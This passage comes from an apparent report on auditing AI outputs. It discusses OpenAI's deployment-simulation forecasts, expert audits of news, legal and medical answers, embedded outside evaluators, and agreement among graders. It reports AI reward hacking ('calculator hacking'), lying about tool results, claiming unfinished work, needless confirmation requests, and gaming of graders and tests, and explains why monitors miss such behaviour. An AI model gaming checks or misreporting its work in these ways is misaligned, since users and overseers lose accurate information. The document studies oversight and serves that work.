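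Patients' behaviour was a similarly misleading sign of good care in the Kenyan clinics. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients looked for care elsewhere after a Penda officer prescribed inappropriate medicine, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicine. The likely reason is that patients who expected a drug were satisfied when they got one. A model trained to keep patients from going elsewhere could learn to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

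In October 2025, OpenAI reported using experts more systematically. Clinicians graded its models' answers in sensitive conversations, including ones about suicide and psychosis. The conversations were chosen for their difficulty rather than sampled at random from live use, so the grades could show whether a newer model handled such conversations better than an older one, but not how often ChatGPT's users had received a bad answer.

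### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking. A model could benefit from this if its training rewarded searching, because the record would show browser use whether or not the model had looked anything up.

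The arithmetic may well be right, so an expert who reads only the answer has no reason to object. A reviewer can notice the trick only by comparing how the model used the browser with what it appeared to be doing.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that an automated audit "would have surfaced" calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when it ran this test. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so it should have been among the easiest to find.

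The audit relied on a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. As described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, it has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have AI graders look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and count the known kinds.
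4. After the release, run the same graders on real replies and compare the rates.

Because the messages come from real users, the unreleased model gets few clues that it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all of those from standard evaluations as tests. This matters for an audit because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

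Williams and colleagues used the method to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They finalised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at data on its real use. The table gives five of the results as rates per 100,000 turns (a turn is one reply from the model). The last column is calculated from the actual rate for GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Chance of at least one case in 1,000 random turns |
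|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact something its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 96% |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 93% |
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 87% |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 30% |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 16% |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall sharply, but the rate more than tripled, to about 21 times the forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a better estimate. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did better on the behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11.

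To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own users' conversations. Any remaining difference from its real behaviour then had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what people were asking. The simulation was the main source of the biggest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that it generated replies through different software from the live service, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. If they are right, the next forecast should be better, but the GPT-5.4 forecast would have given the company false reassurance about a form of gaming it already knew to look for.

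An expert audit of ordinary size would not have helped much either. At GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, a random sample of 1,000 turns has only a 30% chance of containing at least one case. For a 95% chance, the auditors would need to read about 8,500 turns, and they would still have to recognise the case.

### Software reads the traffic and people check a fraction

Experts can't read enough turns to measure behaviour this rare, so AI graders do most of the reading. OpenAI's study used GPT-5 to look for misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, with graders that the company had validated for earlier safety reports. Korom and colleagues similarly propose that AI models grade clinic visits in bulk and doctors check a subset of the grades, much as Pinterest's reviewers do.

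People can check the flagged cases with fairly little effort. At a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, the roughly 700,000 conversations that OpenAI sampled from GPT-5.4's real use would produce about 250 flags for calculator hacking, and one person could read them all. This check is worth doing because nearly all of those flags could be mistakes if the grader wrongly flagged one good turn in 3,000.

Finding the cases the grader missed is much harder. If the grader caught only half of the cases, there would be another 35 per 100,000 among the turns it had passed. A person who read 1,000 of those turns would again have only a 30% chance of seeing one. Auditors can improve their odds by picking turns in which the behaviour is possible, such as those where the model used its browser, but this works only for kinds of gaming they already know about.

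Williams and colleagues assume that their automated search finds any new type of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. On that assumption, they conclude that no new type of misalignment occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's turns in ChatGPT. Their main evidence for the assumption is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, and they describe this evidence as limited.

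### Whose conversations the auditors can use

Privacy rules also limit which outputs anyone can audit. OpenAI's study used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and all use of OpenAI's models through other companies' software or through its Codex agent. It also excluded conversations with attached files, because its software could not process them. OpenAI automatically removed identifying details from the remaining conversations before the evaluations and published only overall rates.

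These exclusions remove much of the work that experts are best placed to grade. The sample omits ChatGPT's summary of a contract that a lawyer uploads, because of the attachment, and discharge summaries that a hospital drafts through its own software. Weighting can't make up for these gaps. OpenAI ran a separate simulation on about 120,000 coding sessions, but the sessions came from its own employees.

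An organisation that uses a model can often see more of its own records than the developer can, but it also faces privacy limits. Penda included only patients who had agreed to its general consent form, and they accounted for 78% of eligible visits. Its data team also read the officers' notes and removed possible identifying details from about 5 in every 10,000. A review board at Cedars-Sinai approved the K Health study, which did not ask individual patients for consent.

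Researchers without access to private conversations can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from people who got free use of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to release their chats. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. OpenAI adds in a companion post that chats people volunteered to share probably under-represent sensitive uses. Someone asking about a frightening symptom or a criminal charge has good reason to keep the conversation private, but doctors and lawyers ought to check the answers to such questions.

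## Audits by outside bodies

People outside an AI company can seldom draw a random sample of its users' conversations, because the company has to keep those conversations private. Most outside auditors therefore write their own questions, put them to the public product and ask specialists to grade the replies. The resulting error rate applies only to the auditors' questions. Users' questions may be easier or harder, and weighting can't correct for the difference.

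### Journalists grade answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports on tests by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. The project team chose 30 questions that audiences had asked, and each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 replies on accuracy, sourcing, whether they separated opinion from fact, whether they added opinions of their own, and whether they gave enough context for a non-expert.

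The journalists found at least one issue in 81% of the replies and at least one "significant" issue in 45%. Sourcing was the most common problem.

| Assistant | Replies with any significant issue | Replies with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The overall 45% is roughly the average of the four assistants' figures, with each assistant counted equally regardless of how many people use it. Without Gemini, the average would be about 34%.

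The choice of questions affects the results even more. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of replies to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and in 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU and BBC list the six questions that produced the most problems and the six that produced the fewest. An audit that used only the six hardest would have reported a rate of about 44%, and one that used only the six easiest about 15%. All 12 came from real audiences, so auditors who use real questions also need to know how often people ask each kind.

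Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its material where possible, and its own journalists graded the replies. The journalists were well placed to notice when an assistant misquoted their organisation. But broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU and BBC use the findings to argue that publishers need more control over their content. These interests don't show that the grades were unfair, but they make the 81% hard to interpret, because strict journalists might find some fault with most short answers that a colleague wrote. Grading such answers in the same way, as METR did with human-written patches, would show how much of the figure is due to strict grading.

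### The same questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put a smaller set of 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's team wrote benchmark answers and graded the replies by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, use of current information, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

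The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Their mistakes were often about when or where a rule applied. Some presented old figures or policies as current. Several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it held in all four nations, which could lead someone to miss a benefit they are entitled to. A reader without specialist knowledge would probably accept such an answer because the rule exists.

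Asking the same question repeatedly reveals errors that come and go. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on three days out of ten, an auditor who asks once has a 70% chance of recording a correct answer. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce about 1,540 replies from each chatbot. These would show in detail how its answers to those questions vary, but very little about how it would answer others.

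### Physicians rate what a patient needs

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) covers medical advice, where a bad answer can do more damage. It uses 100 real electronic consultations from an academic medical centre, in which one doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Physicians altered these cases to produce 1,000 variants. A panel of 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists, judged whether individual actions would benefit or harm the patient, making 12,747 annotations across ten specialties.

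*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, summarises the results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. Their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

A doctor who just reads a reply can easily miss an omission, as most did with the draft about the child with ketoacidosis. Judging actions separately makes omissions easier to catch, because a grader can check the reply against the actions the panel thought the patient needed. It also lets auditors reuse the panel's work. Otherwise, if all 24 systems answered all 1,100 items, someone would have to read 26,400 replies. As with FrontierCode's written criteria, the weakness is that a model may recommend an action the panel didn't consider.

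The thousand variants also come from only 100 cases at one centre, so the benchmark covers a narrower range of medicine than its size suggests. Doctors wrote the original questions. A patient describing the same illness to a chatbot will probably leave out test results and use vaguer words, so the rate of harmful advice could be quite different.

### Failures that look like gaming

Several of these failures are what one would expect from a model that had learned to please a hurried rater. In the news audit, some replies made claims that the cited source did not support, and others gave no source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini repeated material from a satirical radio segment as fact and credited it to Radio France. It linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, but the video contained none of the information in the answer. A rater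 who saw a named broadcaster and a link but did not click might have given the answer a good mark.

The assistants also refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full set, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first study. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists over-confident tone and sycophancy as failures. The low refusal rate and over-confident tone fit Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess. But developers may just have decided that their assistants were refusing too many reasonable questions.

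None of these audits can show where the behaviour came from. The auditors tested a finished product, in which the model works with a search engine, hidden instructions and software that may attach the links. Gemini's rate of sourcing problems was three times that of the next assistant, which suggests a cause particular to Gemini, but any of those parts might be responsible. The wording of the questions may also have contributed, since an assistant told to use Radio France's material might name Radio France even if it found nothing suitable. Following instructions may also explain the results of Naboulsi's citation study, but Naboulsi could compare models before and after post-training. Someone who tests a commercial chatbot through its public website can't make that comparison or see what the training rewarded.

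### What developers can object to

A dispute over legal research tools shows how one developer responded to such an audit. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the tool. The paper's first version, in 2024, covered Thomson Reuters' Practical Law tool but not the one in Westlaw, the company's main research service. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, and they replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools tested.

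Thomson Reuters also objected that its customers rarely asked some of the kinds of question in the study. This is a fair objection to any audit built on a list of questions, and the researchers had deliberately included hard ones, such as questions with a false premise. Auditors can partly answer it by reporting a separate error rate for each kind of question. The developer has the customer conversations that could settle the matter, so a company that makes this objection can publish an error rate for a random sample of its customers' questions. The EBU and BBC similarly ask developers to publish their results regularly for each language and market.

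A more serious objection is that audits go out of date. Developers have changed the legal tools since 2024, so those figures no longer describe the current versions, and the news assistants of mid-2025 are also well out of date. Even between the BBC's two rounds of testing, the share of replies with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Auditors usually respond by repeating the audit. Full Fact plans a series of reports over a year, which should show whether a fault persists when a company replaces its model.

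Developers can also object to an audit's settings. The news audit used free versions, and a paying subscriber might have had better answers. The EBU and BBC chose the free versions because they are the default and probably what most people use. That is a good reason in a study of the general public, but a hospital or law firm that pays for a stronger model can't assume that the rate the audit found applies to its own work.

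### Public chat logs as a stand-in

Auditors who want more realistic questions can take them from conversations that people have agreed to release. OpenAI tested this by running its deployment simulation on WildChat's public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, checked whether bad replies were about as common in this material as in OpenAI's private traffic. Only OpenAI could run this check, because only it knows the private rates.

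In one study, five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, wrote replies in roughly 100,000 public WildChat conversations. An AI grader looked for 19 kinds of bad behaviour in the replies, and the study compared the rates with estimates from at least 200,000 private conversations per model. For 95% of the predictions, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate. If the public conversations suggest 100 cases per 100,000 replies, the real figure could easily be anywhere from 9 to 1,100. This is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to detect whether a failure has become twice as common.

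The public conversations also helped somewhat in comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models on each kind of behaviour, once by their real rates and once by their WildChat rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at close to its real rate, although the people in those conversations had used much older models.

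The results are less encouraging for reward gaming. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of behaviour that the researchers linked to agents, which use tools and work through many steps. These six, which also look most like gaming of the behaviours on the list, are fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, lying about tools and calculator hacking. WildChat has few conversations in which a model works as an agent. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

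Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the AI grader, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect from a confident answer alone.

The same method works on other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that invents difficult conversations to test a model. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order when they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also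 an OpenAI model.

No experts graded any of these replies. If the AI grader misses a certain kind of mistake, it will miss it in both the public and the private conversations, so the two rates can agree while both are far too low. Experts could use the same material, though. For example, doctors could take 300 random medical conversations from WildChat, have current models write the next reply, and grade the replies without knowing which model wrote each one. The users chose to share these conversations, and their questions are now two to three years old, but the questions come from patients rather than auditors.

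### Assessors inside the company

The other way to get closer to real use is to have auditors work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories it set in advance, and it decides what those categories cover.

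METR had weaker rights before this. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have removed any part of their review or stopped its publication, but it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much deeper access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

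Deeper access led to more redaction, which isn't surprising, since people who have read only a summary have few secrets to reveal. But the redactions leave readers with conclusions they can't check. METR also describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information in the assessment, which seems broader than a set of predefined categories.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ by organisation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for those two organisations, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further details of Apollo's.

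| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts of training and test runs |
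| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three organisations can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

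Critics pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it breaks the promise but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled what such evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should fund them.

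These teams can investigate whether training taught a model to game its graders, which an auditor with only a public chatbot cannot determine. One of Apollo Research's two reports will cover what OpenAI's training incentivises models to do. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models can increasingly put a grader's preferences ahead of the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.

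Neither company's arrangement, as announced, includes expert grading of live outputs. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, and METR's work at Anthropic consists of risk assessments. An on-site team could still ask for a random sample of users' medical or legal questions and the model's replies, with identifying details removed, and have doctors or lawyers grade the replies. OpenAI could decline such a request from Transluce, but Transluce has said it will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

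## How often experts agree with one another

When two experts grade the same outputs separately, their percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which they reach the same verdict. This figure can be misleading when bad outputs are rare, because two experts who pass almost every output will agree on almost all of them.

Suppose two doctors at the hospital read the same 100 discharge summaries. Each flags 8, but only 3 of those are the same.

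| | Doctor B flags it | Doctor B passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A flags it | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Doctor A passes it | 5 | 87 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The two doctors agree on 90 of the 100 summaries, since both flag 3 and neither flags 87. But when one doctor flags a summary, there is only a 3 in 8 chance that the other flagged it too.

Kappa allows for this by asking how often the doctors would agree if each flagged 8% of summaries at random. Both would flag the same summary 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time and both would pass it 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64% of the time, which makes 85.28% in total. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the doctors actually cover:

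kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.8528) ÷ (1 − 0.8528) = 0.32.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two doctors each flagged half of the summaries and agreed on 90% of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. In audits for rare gaming, experts flag far fewer outputs, so they would agree on most of them by chance. A high percentage of agreement is therefore weak evidence that the experts recognise the same bad outputs.

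With so few flags, kappa is also unstable. If the doctors had agreed on 5 flags instead of 3, kappa would have risen from 0.32 to 0.59. Auditors should therefore publish the whole two-by-two table.

### What the studies found

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tested models on real tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by people. In HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, doctors decide whether a medical answer meets a written criterion, such as advising emergency care when it is needed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 doctors.

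A few studies have instead asked people to label reward gaming itself. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against an AI grader with a known weakness, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. Five of the paper's authors then judged how visible the shortcut was in 120 answers. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had an annotator check the labels on 305 attempts at programming problems. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) collected 31 human labels on runs in which agents built prediction models from data containing a planted shortcut.

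| What they graded | Whose verdicts | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work | Experts in the same occupation | Model's work better than, worse than or tied with a person's | 70.8% |
| Medical answers | Doctors, usually two per case | Criterion met or not | 77.5%, kappa about 0.36 |
| Answers from a model trained on a flawed grader | Five authors of the paper | Shortcut absent, weak or dominant | 85.1%, weighted kappa 0.87 |
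| Programming attempts | One annotator against mostly AI-made labels | Shortcut or not | 97.0%, kappa 0.94 |
| Programming attempts | One annotator against mostly AI-made labels | Exact category | 78.5% |
| Prediction-model runs, mostly hard cases | People against an AI judge | Gaming or not | 76.0% |

The kappa for medical answers is a rough calculation that uses the overall share of "met" verdicts, 77%, and treats every case as if two doctors had graded it. For comparison, Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa for major depression was 0.28.

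The 70.8% agreement for professional work includes half credit for cases where one expert sees a tie and the other doesn't. Two people who chose "better" or "worse" by tossing a coin would score 50% on this measure, and two who chose at random among all three verdicts would score 56%. Measured from those baselines, the experts were between 34% and 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, about the same as the HealthBench doctors. The average comparison took more than an hour, so the experts weren't rushing. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work the experts could easily tell from a person's. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, as at the hospital, because two graders who nearly always answer "worse" will seldom differ.

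These figures also limit how closely an AI grader can be expected to match experts. OpenAI's grader for professional work agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than they agreed with one another. On HealthBench, the AI grader agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed among themselves. When two doctors disagree, a grader can match only one of them. Doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases, so even an ideal grader would miss half of the verdicts in those cases and match individual doctors at most about 89% of the time overall.

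### Who labelled the gaming

Agreement was higher in the studies by Wang and Jiang than for professional or medical work, but their labellers had an easier job. In Wang and colleagues' study, the five authors who labelled the answers knew which shortcut to look for and had seen examples of each label beforehand. They did not know at what point in training the model wrote each answer or what reward the answer received. Their kappa is higher than their percentage agreement because it is weighted, counting a disagreement between neighbouring labels as a quarter as serious as one between "absent" and "dominant". They were not unanimous on 35 answers, and 34 of those involved only neighbouring labels. This is good evidence that people can recognise a shortcut consistently once someone has described it, but an auditor of a live system usually has no such description.

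Jiang's annotator was not an author and did not know the existing labels, but used a language model to help read the code. Most of the labels under review came from another language model, so the 97% doesn't measure agreement between two experts. The cheating was also unusually blatant. In one of the two set-ups, the agent had instructions to make the tests print a pass "by any means necessary". The annotator disagreed with the labels more often about the kind of cheating, mostly over whether a program printed stored answers outright or had special branches for the known inputs. These disagreements wouldn't affect an audit that only counts gamed outputs.

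In the study by Prasad and colleagues, the human label matched each AI judge's verdict in 19 of the 25 cases (76%) where everyone gave a clear verdict. Prasad and colleagues picked difficult runs, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the judges are right in general. They don't identify the human labellers or report how often the labellers agreed with one another.

None of these studies measures how often two outside specialists would agree that an output is gamed when they aren't looking for a particular shortcut. The figures for professional and medical work are probably the better guide to that.

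### Judging the same work twice

METR's maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written patches that METR used to adjust for their strictness. The projects had already accepted all of these patches, so the maintainers reversed the earlier decision on nearly a third of them. This gives a rough idea of how consistent a project's decisions are over time and between people.

Some of those reversals have causes other than inconsistency. A project's standards may have risen since the original decision, and the maintainers were working without their usual automated checks. The sample also contained only patches that had once been accepted, so verdicts could change only from acceptance to rejection. Kappa can't measure consistency here, because when one side has accepted every patch, chance agreement equals actual agreement and kappa is zero whatever the other side decides. Measuring consistency properly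 would require some patches that the projects had originally rejected.

Experts can also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No doctor in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement between doctors comes from this inconsistency. Auditors can find out by mixing a few outputs that each reviewer has already graded into that reviewer's work some weeks later.

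### Why experts disagree

Missing information is the best-documented cause of disagreement among experts. In a separate exercise, doctors had marked some HealthBench conversations as uncertain for reasons that more information could fix, such as an ambiguous question or a missing detail, and others as uncertain only because medicine has no settled answer. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of the cases with fixable uncertainty, 13.4% of those where medicine has no settled answer, and 13.2% of those with no uncertainty.

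Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference to whether doctors agreed. Perhaps doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. For an audit, the lesson is to give reviewers the case file as well as the model's answer. But this won't remove most of the disagreement, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed.

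Vague criteria are a more commonly suspected cause of disagreement. Doctors disagreed somewhat more over HealthBench criteria that called for a value judgment than over factual ones, but the wording and length of the criteria and answers together explained only about 1% of the variation. *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates AI health assistants, reports a much larger effect from replacing broad principles with specific yes-or-no questions. Kappa between its AI grader and a panel of six clinical experts rose from 0.43 to 0.79. This doesn't show that agreement between two doctors would improve as much, because the study compared software with people and changed the whole grading method. Narrow questions are also easier to agree on partly because they cover less. Two reviewers may give the same answers to ten such questions without considering whether the advice as a whole would help the patient.

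Experts sometimes disagree because some give credit for what an answer implies, while others require it to be stated. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two separate groups of physicians grade the same 5,750 responses, and describes their agreement as "substantial but non-uniform". The groups often differed over responses that were broadly plausible but left something important unstated, such as when to seek emergency care, which patients shouldn't take a medicine, or what follow-up is needed. Auditors can agree beforehand on whether to credit implied information. For advice to patients, requiring important information to be stated seems safer, since patients can't be expected to infer it.

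Graders may also notice the same problem but set different thresholds for calling it gaming. The clearest example comes from two AI judges in the study by Prasad and colleagues, though agreement is calculated the same way for people. In one task, agents had to predict labels that were coin flips, so an honest model could be right only about half the time. The judges had to decide when a higher score was evidence of gaming rather than luck. Across 420 runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 88, including 41 that Opus also flagged. They agreed on 86.4% of runs with a kappa of 0.52, compared with about 0.9 on the other two tasks.

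GPT-5.4 thus flagged most of the runs that Claude flagged, and many others. Even if it had flagged all 49 of Claude's, the difference in strictness would have kept kappa from exceeding 0.67. Setting a shared numerical cutoff would improve agreement more here than training the judges to look more carefully.

Individual doctors' harshness or leniency matters much less in HealthBench. Differences in overall strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. A hospital with similar reviewers would gain little by replacing the strictest one.

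Other disagreements are about what counts as gaming or good work. Jiang's annotator disagreed with the existing labels on nine attempts, five of which involved edits to the test file that the annotator didn't consider shortcuts. In the professional tasks, experts judged structure, style and relevance as well as accuracy. Two competent accountants can prefer different reports, and more information wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

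### What adjudication fixes and what it hides

Audits usually settle disagreements by adjudication, in which the graders discuss the case or a third expert decides. This works well when someone has made a mistake. In two of Jiang's nine disagreements, the AI judge had faulted a program for always printing the same output, even though that output was correct for every input. Anyone who notices this will change the label. Adjudication also works for disputes about definitions if the adjudicator writes down a rule and applies it to every similar case, including those already graded.

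In disputes about quality, the adjudicator can only pick a side, and the choice can greatly affect the result. The hospital's two doctors flagged 13 summaries between them. The share of bad summaries is 3% if both doctors have to flag a summary and 13% if one flag is enough. A third doctor ruling on the 10 disputed summaries could arrive at any figure in between. The hospital should publish the original verdicts alongside the final rate, because readers who see only "7% after adjudication" will think the figure is more certain than it is.

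Voting hides disagreement in the same way. All 120 answers in the audit by Wang and colleagues had a majority label, but for 19 of them only three of the five authors agreed on that label. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases have exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement is between one doctor and another, and a third doctor would decide the result alone. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every verdict. Otherwise, a model that sided with a minority of doctors looks the same as one that was simply wrong. They cite a calculation by Chen and colleagues that when experts' reference labels are only 70% reproducible, an AI system's agreement with those labels can range from 40% to 100%.

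Adjudicators also normally see only the disputed cases. At the hospital, nobody would recheck the 87 summaries that both doctors passed, where a well-disguised error is most likely to be. The third doctor should therefore review a random sample of those too.

### When the experts agree and are wrong

All 12 teachers who watched the video on meiosis accepted its mistake about when DNA is copied, so no measure of agreement could have revealed the problem. Training a model on people's approval makes such shared errors more likely. The two AI judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25 clear cases that Prasad's annotators labelled. The human label contradicted them on five of those 23, though the humans may have been the ones who erred.

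Sometimes the experts' own answer is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems and their solutions from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day. Chandra and colleagues at first concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong. They then went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the specialists had corrected these errors, all the disputed answers turned out to be right.

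GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The one problem it missed was to find an equation for a given curve, and the intended solution depends on a rather loose reading of the question. No other model solved it either.

The check that Chandra and colleagues describe covers answers they had first marked wrong. If a specialist and the model had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had reason to recheck them. A shared mistake is unlikely when two separate calculations produce the same complicated number. But some specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the calculations may not always have been separate.

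A larger review found the same problem in older physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In three benchmarks built from published exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the model for only 4 of 152 failures. They attributed the rest to flawed questions, wrong reference answers, or software that didn't recognise a correct answer written in another form. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was the equivalent √6P/18.

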